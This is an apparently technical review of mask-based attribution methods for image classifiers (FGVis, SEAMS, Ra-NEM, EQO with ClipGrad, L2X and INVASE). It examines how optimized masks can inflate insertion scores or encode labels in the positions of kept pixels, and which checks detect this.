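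$$\gamma_i = \bar\gamma_i \cdot \big[\,b_i^- \le h_i(\Phi(x,m)) \le b_i^+\,\big]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Once a unit is outside its bounds, the optimizer gets no gradient through it and has no reason to push it further. The forward computation stays the same, so the original network still produces the score. The rule therefore discourages new features without strictly forbidding them.

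In the previous section's test with absent classes, the unprotected search succeeded on every photograph. With the gradient rule, it succeeded on 0.2% of photographs for VGG16 and on none for the other three networks. The finer masks were also useful on photographs of diseased eyes. FGVis detected small red lesions in 86% of the images that contained them, compared with 50% for an earlier method with coarser maps.

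The gradient rule requires access to the network's internal activations, and it can conceal real behaviour. If something in the photograph is keeping a unit inactive, hiding it would activate the unit, but the rule discourages masks that would reveal this. The rule also doesn't prevent one-sided selection. The dog classifier has no internal units, so a mask that keeps only positive background pixels doesn't break the rule. In a deep network, a mask can similarly keep the features that favour a class and drop those that count against it. The near-zero results suggest that such selection is rarely enough to produce the *least* likely class, but it may be enough to produce a class that is already plausible under the network's predictions.

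### Completeness and soundness

Gupta and colleagues turned the problem of masks that support a wrong label, like the "frog" mask for a bird, into a measurement, with terms from logic. A complete proof system can prove every true statement, and a sound one can prove no false statement. They treat "the model gives this image label $a$" as the statement, the model's output $f_a(x)$ as its degree of truth, and the mask as the proof. If $A_a$ is the insertion AUC of the mask that the method makes for label $a$, the two scores are

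$$\text{completeness} = \min\left\{\frac{\max(A_a, \epsilon_1)}{f_a(x)},\, 1\right\} \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left\{\frac{\max(f_a(x), \epsilon_2)}{A_a},\, 1\right\}$$

The small constants $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ limit the influence of labels with negligible probability. For each image, Gupta and colleagues take the worst score over the labels, then average over images.

In one of their examples, a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". With a weak total-variation penalty, their masks have insertion AUCs of 0.70 and 0.29. Completeness is perfect, but the AUC for "desktop computer" is more than twice the classifier's original probability, so soundness is 0.13/0.29, or about 0.44. With a penalty ten times stronger, the AUCs are 0.65 and 0.15. Completeness falls only to 0.97, and soundness rises to 0.89.

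The trade is less favourable across many ImageNet photographs. Gupta and colleagues optimized masks for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, with and without each precaution:

| Mask | Total-variation penalty | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | No | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| 224 × 224 | Yes | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 56 × 56, enlarged | No | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 56 × 56, enlarged | Yes | 0.71 | 0.75 |

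These scores consider only the two most probable labels for each image. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the researchers checked all ten labels. With the penalty, enlarging a coarse mask raised soundness from 0.58 to 0.84 and lowered completeness only from 0.86 to 0.84. It also lowered the ordinary insertion AUC from 0.77 to 0.74, so someone who chose settings by that score alone would have left this step out.

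They also prove that smoothness helps for linear classifiers, even when the input isn't an image. They shuffle the features into random order and allow only masks that keep one unbroken run of them. If the run is long enough, with high probability some run supports the predicted label and none supports the opposite one. The reason is the same as for the 5 by 5 blocks. Shuffling breaks up groups of contributions that share a sign, so a long run is a fair sample of the whole input.

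A method can get a high soundness score without being good. A random ranking scored 0.69 on Imagenette. The masking network from Phang and colleagues scored 0.84, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the network returning the same mask regardless of the label, so its masks were never chosen to support a wrong label. Fong and Vedaldi's method scored only 0.60 in an adapted implementation, despite its penalty and coarse mask. Gupta and colleagues describe the two measures as a sanity check, not as proof that a method is safe to rely on. Even a perfect result would show only that the method's masks track the model's confidence in each label, not that the model used the selected pixels.

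### Whether an artifact is a failure

Fong and Vedaldi regard artifacts as failures because they want to explain how a classifier behaves in normal use. Gupta and colleagues take the same precautions but disagree with the usual reasoning. They argue that "artifact" has no meaning if the only evidence is the model and its data, because something that looks like an artifact to a person may matter to the network. In their view, the reason to smooth a mask is to improve soundness, not to make the mask look more natural.

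In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) say a classifier *overinterprets* an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to people. They argue that if a model relies on such regions, a faithful method should return nonsensical explanations, and a method biased towards sensible ones would mislead its users.

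Their procedure, backward selection, starts from the full image and repeatedly finds the pixel whose loss lowers the classifier's confidence the least, then replaces it with the dataset's average colour. The pixels that survive longest form the subset. On CIFAR-10, they kept 5% of each image, about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. A ResNet20 trained on ordinary images classified 92.5% of these subsets correctly, the same as for full images, and was slightly more confident on the subsets than on full images, on average. Four people classified such subsets correctly 19.2% of the time, while human accuracy on full images is roughly 94%.

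On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed only about 9% of an image on average to reach 90% confidence. The selected pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they followed the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

To test whether the subsets reflected real patterns in the data, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on nothing else. They reduced every training and test image to its 5% subset and trained from scratch:

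| Pixels in training and test images | ResNet20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| All | 92.5% |
| 5% from backward selection | 92.5% |
| 5% at random | 50.3% |

The result also held when one architecture selected the pixels and another learned from them. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy with 10% of the pixels, compared with about 77% for the standard version on full images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixel subsets are valid statistical signals in the benchmarks. They distinguish these subsets from adversarial examples because the kept pixels are unmodified.

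This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Backward selection chose the pixels using the original network's confidence in its predicted class, so the positions of the kept pixels may encode the label, and the new network may be predicting from those positions. The random subsets don't control for this, because their positions carry no information about the label. A better control would be to paint every kept pixel the same colour and train on the positions alone. If accuracy stayed near 92%, the experiment would provide little evidence about signals in the original photographs.

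Using unmodified pixels isn't much of a safeguard either. Gupta and colleagues' mask for "frog" also scored well with unmodified pixels from a picture of a bird. Networks already trained on full images mostly failed on each other's subsets. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but on the same subsets another ResNet18 reached 25.8%, and two other architectures reached 29.2% and 27.5%. Carter and colleagues infer that different networks rely on different patterns, but it could equally mean that each search found a peculiarity in how one network responds to nearly blank images.

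Both sides therefore have a point. A smooth mask for the pizza might cover the pizza and hide that the classifier responds to plates. An unconstrained mask might reveal that the classifier responds to 51 pixels on a blank background, even though that response doesn't contribute to the classification when the other 973 pixels are visible.

An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by changing the marked evidence, leaving the rest of the image intact, and checking whether the prediction changes. If the classifier relies on plates, it should give "pizza" a higher probability in ordinary photographs of plates and tables with no pizza on them, and a lower one when the pizza is on a plain board. These images are unmasked, so a response to the mask's pattern can't explain the result. When the marked pixels don't correspond to something nameable, like a plate, the experimenter can replace only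 those pixels with plausible content, for example from similar photographs. If the classifier relies on them, the prediction should change more than it does when other sets of pixels with the same number and spacing are replaced. Several replacements are better than one, because the classifier might respond to a particular replacement.

A clear effect shows that the mask marks something the model uses on real images, however strange it looks. No effect suggests that the mask relies on behaviour that occurs only on masked images, unless the rest of the picture holds enough duplicate evidence to replace what the experimenter changed. The experimenter can check for this by changing the suspected duplicates too. The test won't detect one-sided selection, since the 1,000 positive background pixels in the dog example would pass it. Detecting that requires a soundness test, in which the experimenter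 uses the same method to look for support for another label.

### Sufficient pixels in current practice

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, published in July 2026, rely on random variation more than on smoothness. Their method, SEAMS, gives every pixel its own mask value and has no total-variation penalty. It computes the mask from non-negative numbers $u_i$, one per pixel:

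$$m_i = \text{clip}\left(\alpha\,\frac{u_i}{\text{mean}(u)},\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

The budget $\alpha$ is also learned, and the objective penalizes it. Because the formula divides by the mean, raising one pixel's number lowers the mask values of the others. This pushes most values close to 0 or 1.

Two sources fill the removed area. One is a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, and the other is a distractor, which is the same photograph after strong rotation, distortion and recolouring. If $\tilde x$ is the combined image, SEAMS minimizes

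$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\big\|g(T(\tilde x)) - g(x)\big\|^2\Big] + \lambda\,\alpha$$

where $g$ is the output to preserve, such as a class probability, and $T$ is a random crop, rotation, blur and change of colour. SEAMS draws new distractors and a new $T$ at every step, which makes it hard for a mask to depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. The squared difference also removes the incentive to push a class probability above its original value.

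Trędowicz and colleagues describe their masks as "compact sufficient explanations", not importance maps in the usual sense. In a picture of a basket of strawberries, a few berries are enough to preserve the prediction, so the mask leaves out the rest, even though each of them may influence the output.

Their deletion results agree with this. They tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, with ROAD, removing the top-ranked pixels first and filling them in by interpolating from their surroundings. Lower class probability is better on this test, and SEAMS did worse, averaging 39.7% against 23.2% for the best competing methods. A mask that marks one sufficient set of pixels leaves duplicate evidence in the image, which would explain the higher probability.

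SEAMS did much better in the opposite test, where only the top 10% of pixels remained. It preserved a class probability of 74.2%, compared with 23.7% for Extremal Perturbations. The test favours scattered pixels over compact regions, which probably accounts for some of that gap and exaggerates the disadvantage of a smooth mask. In a related comparison on the smaller ViT-S/16, keeping a random 10% of the pixels preserved 51.6%, because interpolation can rebuild a picture from evenly spread samples, while keeping a solid box in the centre preserved 13.5%.

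The pixels are also sufficient only with the right background. On ten photographs, the masks preserved an average class probability of 0.934 when a blurred copy filled the removed area and 0.682 when grey did. For a photograph of a coucal (a bird), the probabilities were 1.000 and 0.261. Trędowicz and colleagues say that the masks are sufficient together with the background used in the optimization. For the coucal, the blurred surroundings supplied much of the evidence, but the mask does not show this.

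They also compared masks for ViT-S/16 with masks for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. They measured overlap as the area two masks share divided by the area they cover together. Masks from repeated runs on the same network overlapped by about 0.6, but masks for the two networks overlapped by only 0.13. The top 10% of pixels from a ViT-S/16 mask still preserved 53.6% of the class probability on ConvNeXt-Tiny, compared with 58.8% on ViT-S/16 itself. Random pixels preserved 43.9% on ConvNeXt-Tiny. This makes it less likely that the masks work only because of a quirk of one network. It also means that pixels can be sufficient for a network even when its own mask mostly selects different ones.

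## Checking a method trained on the insertion or deletion curve itself

The searches described so far optimize a mask, which researchers then grade with an insertion or deletion curve. A method can also optimize the area under the curve directly. In October 2026, Møller and colleagues argued that if the curves measure faithfulness, as many researchers assume, then optimizing them is the principled way to get a faithful attribution. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, first posted in September 2025 and revised in November 2026, Siyu Zhang and Kenneth McMillan instead optimize the insertion curve to find out what produces a high score. Their optimizer gets excellent scores, largely by making the classifier process the image in an unusual way.

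### Training a network to rank pixels

Møller and colleagues call their method Ra-NEM, for Ranking Neural Explanation Mask. It is an amortized explainer that uses the original classifier, with frozen weights, as the evaluator. The masking network takes the classifier's hidden activations for an image as input, not the image itself, and outputs one score per pixel.

Computing the area under one insertion curve exactly would take 50,176 runs of the classifier for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. But the area is a mean over the steps of the curve, so a random step gives an unbiased estimate of it:

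$$\text{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \mathbb{E}_{k}\Big[f_c\big(\Phi(x, m^{(k)})\big)\Big]$$

Here $k$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $d$, and $m^{(k)}$ keeps the $k$ top-ranked pixels. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the classifier on an image, note the most probable class, and compute the pixel scores.
2. Draw $k$ at random, add random noise to every score, and keep the $k$ pixels with the highest totals.
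3. Fill the other pixels with zeros, random noise or a blurred copy of the image, choosing among these operators at random for each batch.
4. Run the frozen classifier on the masked image, and adjust the masking network to make the original class more probable.

Møller and colleagues draw six values of $k$ for each image, one from each sixth of the range. $k$ fixes the number of kept pixels, so the masking network can't improve its score by keeping more, and the method needs no sparsity penalty.

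The noise on the scores comes from the Gumbel distribution, which makes the selection equivalent to drawing pixels one by one with better odds for higher scores, so low-ranked pixels are sometimes selected. A small change in one score usually leaves the same $k$ pixels selected, which makes gradient descent difficult. Ra-NEM therefore runs the classifier with a strict mask of zeros and ones, but computes gradients as if each entry were a smooth function of the distance between that pixel's score and the $k$-th highest. This gives the largest adjustments to pixels close to the cut-off.

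Every training step keeps the top-ranked pixels, so it corresponds to a point on an insertion curve. Møller and colleagues prove a connection to the deletion curve by assuming that the model is monotonic, meaning that restoring a feature never lowers the output. They concede that this assumption is unrealistic for many models but say the method is reasonable without it. The linear dog classifier, for example, is not monotonic because half of its background pixels subtract from the score.

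They tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. The score is the insertion AUC, with blur as the operator, minus the deletion AUC, with zeros. The table compares it with RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, and with Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph:

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Mean |
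|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

Ra-NEM came first on three of the classifiers and fifth of nine methods on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suspect that it sometimes focuses on the wrong area because, once trained, it predicts which pixels matter without measuring the effect of masking them. Skipping that step also makes it fast, at about 0.004 seconds per image compared with almost 13 seconds for RISE.

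They also measured the minimal deletion set, which is the share of the image that must be removed, in order of attribution, before the predicted class changes. On ResNet50, this was 16.8% with Ra-NEM's ranking and 24.2% with RISE's. On ConvNeXt, the figures were 21.2% and 43.8%.

Before Ra-NEM, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues published AHA, a trained explainer that optimizes the insertion and deletion curves together, in *Learn to Rank* (April 2026). They warn that an explainer trained on single pixels could exploit fine artifacts specific to the classifier's architecture. AHA therefore ranks square regions during training, on a grid whose size and position change at random. Ra-NEM ranks pixels individually. Møller and colleagues see the lack of spatial smoothing as an advantage, particularly on ConvNeXt and ViT, which process images in patches, but it also leaves Ra-NEM without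 the protection that coarse masks provide.

### Finding out what the insertion curve rewards

Zhang and McMillan's optimizer is called Ensemble Quantile Optimization, or EQO. It works on one image at a time, with the classifier frozen, and finds five masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. The masks are nested:

$$m^{(0.1)}_i \le m^{(0.3)}_i \le m^{(0.5)}_i \le m^{(0.7)}_i \le m^{(0.9)}_i \quad \text{for every pixel } i$$

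EQO optimizes the smallest mask first, usually for 100 steps, and builds each larger mask by adding to the one before. A pixel included in one mask therefore stays in every larger one, just as an inserted pixel stays in the image on an insertion curve. Without this rule, each of the five masks could rely on a different pattern, and no single ranking of the pixels would reproduce them all.

The unconstrained version raises the class score at each size and has no penalty on ragged masks. On ImageNet with ResNet50, it reached an insertion AUC of 0.849, while the best standard method in the comparison reached 0.566. But its deletion AUC was 0.207, the worst in the table.

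A poor deletion score doesn't settle whether EQO games its score. SEAMS's masks also did badly on deletion, probably because they left duplicate evidence in the photograph. EQO's masks look suspiciously fragmented, but that doesn't settle it either. Zhang and McMillan found that on VGG16, the largest connected piece of the top 20% of pixels contained only 2.4% of those pixels.

They suspected *pathway rerouting*, in which the model produces the right output for a masked image through internal computation that did not support the original prediction. The insertion curve can't reveal this because it records only the output, so they used three other checks to look for it.

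### An all-black image

The test with a black image asks whether the method can produce a class when there is no evidence for any class. Zhang and McMillan took the procedure from Wagner and colleagues:

1. Give the method an entirely black image and record which class the classifier predicts for it.
2. Pick another class, and optimize the masks to support that class.
3. Apply the final mask and check whether the classifier now predicts the requested class.
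4. Repeat for all 999 remaining ImageNet classes.

A uniform grey replaces removed pixels, so the optimizer can only draw in shades between black and grey. Any class that appears must come from the drawing. Unconstrained EQO succeeded in 92.8% to 100% of trials on the convolutional networks.

This result is strong evidence that the optimizer can invent features that are not in the image. It is weaker evidence about any particular attribution, because an optimizer that can draw a limousine on a black canvas may not draw one on a photograph that already contains one. Finding out whether it does requires examining the masks the method made for real photographs.

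### Removing the channels behind the original prediction

The next check does this by damaging the classifier. A channel is a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. Zhang and McMillan identify the channels that supported the original prediction, disable them, and see how much of the insertion score survives:

1. Run the classifier on the intact photograph and record the probability of the predicted class.
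2. In the last block of feature layers, set each channel to zero in turn. Find the one whose loss lowers that probability the most, and leave it at zero.
3. Repeat until the probability is half its original value or less.
4. With those channels still at zero, recompute the insertion curve for the attribution.

The result is a ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{ablated}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{intact}}}$$

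If an attribution works through the same channels as the original prediction, much of its score should disappear, and $\rho$ should be low. On ResNet50, $\rho$ was about 0.38 to 0.46 for the eight standard methods with competitive insertion scores, and 0.822 for unconstrained EQO.

An insertion curve ends with the whole photograph, which gives a probability of at most 0.5 once the chosen channels are set to zero. Yet EQO's average over the curve is still about 0.70 (82% of 0.849), so many of the partly blank images must produce a higher probability than the complete photograph does in the same damaged network. The masks evidently supply something to the other channels that the photograph does not.

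Zhang and McMillan checked whether the number of disabled channels could explain the result. On VGG16, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen channels, and the ratios stayed close to 1 for every method. They also repeated the ablation at three layers with three stopping points each. Unconstrained EQO had the highest ratio in all nine combinations, ahead of the next method by at least 0.25.

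The check can also find rerouting when the insertion score gives little reason to suspect it. On a set of bird photographs, unconstrained EQO had an insertion AUC of 0.783, not much better than Grad-CAM's 0.743. But its ratio was 0.736, compared with 0.482 for Grad-CAM.

### Comparing the activations

The remaining check compares the classifier's hidden activations on each partly restored image with its activations on the intact photograph, and averages the result along the insertion curve. Zhang and McMillan use mean squared difference, where lower is better, and cosine similarity, where higher is better. Cosine similarity measures how closely the patterns of activations match and is unaffected by their overall strength.

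In the last block of ResNet50, unconstrained EQO had a mean squared difference of 1.494, while no other method exceeded 0.82. But EQO's cosine similarity was 0.592, better than the 0.485 of Integrated Gradients. This suggests that EQO drives many units far beyond their usual strength, which increases the squared difference but isn't reflected in the cosine similarity.

This check is the least conclusive on its own. A mostly blank image produces unusual activations no matter which method chose the visible pixels, and Integrated Gradients has both poor similarity and a poor insertion score. Large deviations are more troubling when the output is high, because the classifier is then making a confident prediction from unusual activations.

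### ClipGrad and the insertion score it gives up

Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, blocks changes to the mask that would work by pushing the activations away from their original values. Like Wagner and colleagues' FGVis, it filters the incoming gradient $\bar\gamma_i$ at each unit. If $\tilde h_i$ and $h_i$ are the unit's activations on the masked and intact images, the strictest version, called value matching, replaces the gradient with

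$$\gamma_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar\gamma_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \tilde h_i > h_i \\ 0 & \text{if } \bar\gamma_i < 0 \text{ and } \tilde h_i \le h_i \\ \bar\gamma_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A positive gradient means that more activation would raise the class score. The optimizer can't use that gradient if the unit is already more active than it was on the photograph, and it can't reduce a unit's activation if the unit is already less active than it was. It can still move a unit back towards its original value. FGVis blocks those steps too once a unit is outside its bounds.

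A looser version, inactive binary matching, only prevents the optimizer from switching on units that were inactive on the photograph. Another version prevents only decreases in activation. It failed the black-image test on VGG16, producing the requested class 95.2% of the time. In that test, stopping the mask from adding activation seems to matter more than stopping it from removing activation.

The effect is clearest on ConvNeXt-Tiny, where Zhang and McMillan ran all the checks on the same set of methods. In the table, the two ClipGrad rows use the same optimizer as unconstrained EQO:

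| Method | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Cosine similarity | Ratio $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.588 | 0.229 | 0.728 | 0.553 |
| RISE | 0.541 | 0.240 | 0.713 | 0.514 |
| Unconstrained EQO | 0.791 | 0.279 | 0.294 | 0.865 |
| ClipGrad, value matching | 0.513 | 0.171 | 0.737 | 0.492 |
| ClipGrad, inactive binary matching | 0.606 | 0.119 | 0.685 | 0.573 |

Value matching lowered insertion AUC by 0.278, to below the score of Grad-CAM, which doesn't optimize insertion. The looser rule still scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM. On the black image, unconstrained EQO produced the requested class in every trial, while the two rules reduced this to 0.1% and 0.4% of trials.

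The ratio and the deletion AUC are better evidence for ClipGrad than the cosine column, because both improved and ClipGrad does not optimize either of them. The cosine column is not independent evidence, because the rule is designed to keep activations close to their original values.

Some of the insertion score that EQO lost was probably legitimate, because a rule this strict also blocks some legitimate changes. For instance, hiding a distracting object may strengthen a unit that really contributes to the prediction. The size of the loss also depends on the operator used to fill the removed area. On VGG16, value matching lowered the insertion AUC from 0.682 to 0.487 with zeros and from 0.888 to 0.628 with blur.

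### Limits of these checks

The channel ablation does not carry over well to vision transformers. On DeiT-Small, Zhang and McMillan disabled image patches instead of channels. Unconstrained EQO had a ratio of 0.453 and value matching had 0.397, a small but reliable difference. But two standard methods, AttnLRP and SLOC, had higher ratios of 0.467 and 0.462, so this test would have flagged them before EQO. The case for rerouting on the transformer depends on the black image and on the activations in the last attention layer, where EQO deviated more than the other methods.

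The check also has no fixed threshold for passing. With value matching on VGG16, $\rho$ ranged from 0.209 to 0.588 depending on the layer and the stopping point, so a ratio of 0.5 can't be interpreted by itself. An experimenter has to run several methods under identical conditions and look for an outlier.

The experiments filled removed areas with solid colours or blur. Other operators remain untested and could give different results, since Picard and colleagues found that changing the operator can change how methods rank on deletion. In its usual setting, EQO already changes the fill colour at every step, so some variety during optimization is not enough to prevent rerouting.

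A low ratio shows that the masked image depends on the same channels as the photograph, but a mask can stimulate those channels artificially. For example, if a classifier recognizes balloons with a channel that responds to ovals, an oval patch could activate that channel without showing any of the balloon. Disabling the channel would then destroy the score, and the attribution would look faithful.

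### Parameter randomization

Møller and colleagues also tested Ra-NEM with a different check, taken from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The experimenter replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or layer by layer, and compares the new attribution with the original. A method that only traces the edges in a photograph would return much the same map for both networks, so its map could not show what the trained network had learned.

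For Ra-NEM, the rank correlation between the original and new attributions averaged 0.051 across the four classifiers, where a value near zero means that the ranking changed almost completely. The individual correlations were 0.091, −0.096, 0.182 and 0.029. The negative value partly cancels the others, but the average is still low, at about 0.10, when the signs are ignored.

Møller and colleagues conclude that Ra-NEM depends on the model and has not learned a shortcut such as outlining the main object. They add that this is unsurprising, since the masking network receives only the classifier's hidden activations. But that weakens their conclusion considerably, because randomizing the classifier scrambles the masking network's only input, and its output would change whatever it had learned. A network trained to outline objects from the same activations would very likely pass the randomization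 test too.

AHA has the opposite problem. Its explainer processes the image through a separate vision network and never receives the classifier's activations. If the classifier were randomized and the target class kept the same, AHA's basic version would return exactly the same map. In both cases the explainer's design determines the result, so the test provides little evidence about whether the attributions are faithful. A fairer test would be to train a new explainer for the randomized classifier and compare its maps with the original ones.

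Schinagl and colleagues show that an explainer can fail to reflect a change in the classifier. They retrained a vision transformer on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses appeared with a small white circle, until the transformer relied on the circle. The explainer they had trained for the original transformer still highlighted the usual features of the class and not the circle. It highlighted the circle only after several steps of further optimization against the retrained transformer.

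Even a well-designed randomization test would not detect rerouting. A mask that exploits the peculiarities of one network must depend on that network's weights, so it should change when the weights do, and the method should pass. Failing the test can also be misleading. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data and the task. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) cites a case in which Integrated Gradients failed when the comparison ignored the signs of its scores and passed when it included them.

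### How Ra-NEM stands

Ra-NEM did well on most of the tests that Møller and colleagues ran, but those tests differ in how much they add to the training objective:

| Check | Result for Ra-NEM | Relation to its training |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.494, the highest mean | Close to the objective, with operators from training |
| Minimal deletion set | Smaller than for RISE on both networks tested | Related to the objective, with an operator from training |
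| Training on noise alone | 0.465, compared with 0.468 for all three operators | Same objective, new operators |
| Stability under slight input noise | Best mean of the methods tested | Separate from the objective |
| Parameter randomization | Correlation of 0.051 | Separate, but the design almost guarantees a pass |
| Black image | Not run | |
| Channel ablation | Not run | |
| Activation similarity | Not run | |

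The version trained on noise alone gives the most reassuring result. Møller and colleagues scored it on ConvNeXt with blur and zeros, neither of which was used in its training, and it did almost as well as the full version. Its rankings therefore can't depend on the exact appearance of one kind of filling. They could still depend on patterns that work with many fillings, since Żołna and colleagues found that masks trained against one classifier also caused others to make mistakes.

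The deletion results are also somewhat encouraging. Training keeps the top-ranked pixels and never removes them from an intact photograph, so the deletion test differs somewhat from the training task. Unconstrained EQO had excellent insertion scores but very poor deletion scores, and Ra-NEM doesn't show that pattern. Stability is weaker evidence, because a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

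Ra-NEM might reroute less than EQO because an amortized explainer can't fit each photograph separately. But Ra-NEM trains against a frozen classifier with no smoothness constraint, and its objective rewards any increase in the class probability, even above that of the intact photograph. None of this shows whether rerouting occurs.

Most of the missing checks are practical to run. Channel ablation and activation similarity require only a finished ranking and access to the classifier, and both teams used ResNet50 and VGG16. The black-image test would take more work. Ra-NEM always explains the classifier's top prediction, so someone would first have to train a version that accepts a requested class, as AHA does.

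One of Møller and colleagues' own examples, a photograph of a hammer, would be a good place to start. Ra-NEM marks the shaft and the outline of the head, and they infer that ConvNeXt doesn't need most of the head to recognize the hammer. They may be right, but the kept pixels around the head also form the shape of a hammer against whatever fills the rest of the image, and the classifier could be responding to that shape. An experimenter could replace the interior of the head in the full photograph with another plausible surface, leave the outline unchanged, and see whether ConvNeXt still recognizes the hammer.

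## How a trained selector passes the label through its choice of features

Ra-NEM trains its masking network against a frozen classifier, so only the masking network can adapt. In joint training, the predictor adapts too, and the two networks can learn a code in which the position of a kept feature indicates a label, even if the feature itself is unrelated to that label.

### Joint training in L2X and INVASE

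*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduces L2X, a method based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The user chooses a number $k$, and L2X looks for the $k$ features of each input whose values $x_S$ are most informative about the label $y$. When L2X is used to explain a model, $y$ comes from that model's output.

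Up to a constant, the mutual information equals the expected log-probability of $y$ given $x_S$. Nobody can compute that probability exactly for a typical model, so Chen and colleagues substitute the output of a predictor network. The substitution can only lower the expected log-probability, so they train the selector and the predictor to maximize it. This gives the joint objective from the first section, with a hard limit $|m|\le k$ in place of the penalty $\lambda\,|m|$.

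The selector scores every feature to form a mask. L2X then draws a feature $k$ times, with higher-scoring features more likely to be drawn, ignores repeats, and sets the features it did not draw to zero. A smooth approximation to the draw lets gradients reach the selector.

With a fixed $k$, the selector keeps the same number of features for easy and difficult inputs. INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number vary. Its selector gives each feature a separate probability of being kept, and the objective subtracts $\lambda$ for each kept feature. INVASE also trains a third network on the full input, which reduces noise in the training signal without changing which solution is best. Jethani and colleagues therefore treat L2X and INVASE as two versions of one problem.

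The trouble comes from what the predictor learns. The derivation needs the probability of the label given certain feature values, but the predictor trains only on subsets that the selector has picked. It therefore estimates the second of these probabilities, not the first:

$$p(y\mid x_S) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(y\mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S)$$

The two can differ whenever the selector's choice depends on features that it then hides. In L2X's derivation, the predictor may use a separate rule for each subset $S$, so it can give a fixed answer for each subset regardless of the feature values.

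To read the label from the selector's choice of features, the predictor has to detect which features are missing. This is trivial when a mask token replaces the removed features, and nearly as easy when zeros do. As Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) point out in *Hide&Seek*, the predictor only has to learn what a single fill-in value means. With zeros, however, a kept feature whose value is already zero looks like a removed one. In images of handwritten digits, where black background pixels are usually zero, a code would have to use pixels from the pen stroke, which still offers plenty of positions to choose from.

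### How much a single pixel can carry

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Choosing one of the 784 pixels can carry $\log_2 784 \approx 9.6$ bits of information, and identifying one of ten digits takes only $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$. Choosing two pixels allows 306,936 possible pairs, or about 18.2 bits. The selector is a neural network that processes the whole image, so it can recognize the digit and then keep a pixel whose position encodes it.

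Jethani and colleagues prove that the objective favours such a code. Suppose that the label is a function of the input, that there are $K$ possible labels and $d$ features with $K \le d$, and that the penalty grows with the number of kept features. At the optimum, the selector then keeps at most one feature of any input. Their proof assumes a mask token and networks flexible enough to represent the solution, and it runs roughly like this:

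1. Because the input determines the label, the selector can work out the label.
2. There are $d$ masks that keep one feature and one mask that keeps none. That makes $d+1$ masks, enough to give every label its own.
3. The predictor learns which mask belongs to which label and gives the correct label a probability of 1. Its log-probability is then 0, the highest possible value.
4. Keeping more features can't improve the prediction any further, but it does increase the penalty.

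If the real evidence for a digit takes 50 pixels, a selector that shows all of it achieves an objective of at best $-50\lambda$, while the code achieves at least $-\lambda$. The code's average is slightly above $-\lambda$ because the most common label can use the empty mask, which incurs no penalty. Jethani and colleagues saw signs of this in a jointly trained method they built for comparison, which encoded the digits 1 and 7 by selecting a few pixels or none.

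The result needs qualifying for L2X, which does not penalize extra features until their number reaches $k$. With a large $k$, the code is therefore only one of many equally good solutions. It becomes the preferred one if the user looks for the smallest $k$ that still allows accurate prediction, which is the natural way to get a short explanation.

A selector can also encode labels that are uncertain. Jethani and colleagues extend the argument by letting each mask stand for a set of class probabilities. With 784 pixels and at most one kept, there are 785 possible masks, enough to transmit the probability of one class in a two-class problem to within 0.001. A predictor with well-calibrated uncertainty may therefore still be using only the positions of the kept pixels.

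### Results on digits and chest X-rays

The lemma describes the optimum, which gradient descent might never reach. Jethani and colleagues tested whether it does by training L2X and INVASE on 60,000 MNIST digits. For each method, they tried several values of $k$ or $\lambda$ and kept the setting that selected the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the accuracy of a model trained on whole images. For L2X, that setting selected a single pixel.

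They then scored the same selections with another predictor, EVAL-X, which they had trained on masks that kept each pixel at random with probability one half. Positions chosen at random say nothing about the label, so this predictor had no code to learn. They ran the same comparison on chest X-rays, where the label was either "normal" or "cardiomegaly", an enlarged heart:

| Data | Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the predictor trained on random masks |
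|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| MNIST | INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| Chest X-rays | L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Chest X-rays | INVASE | At least 73.0% | 52.3% |

With whole images, a model reached 97.8% on the digits and 78.0% on the X-rays.

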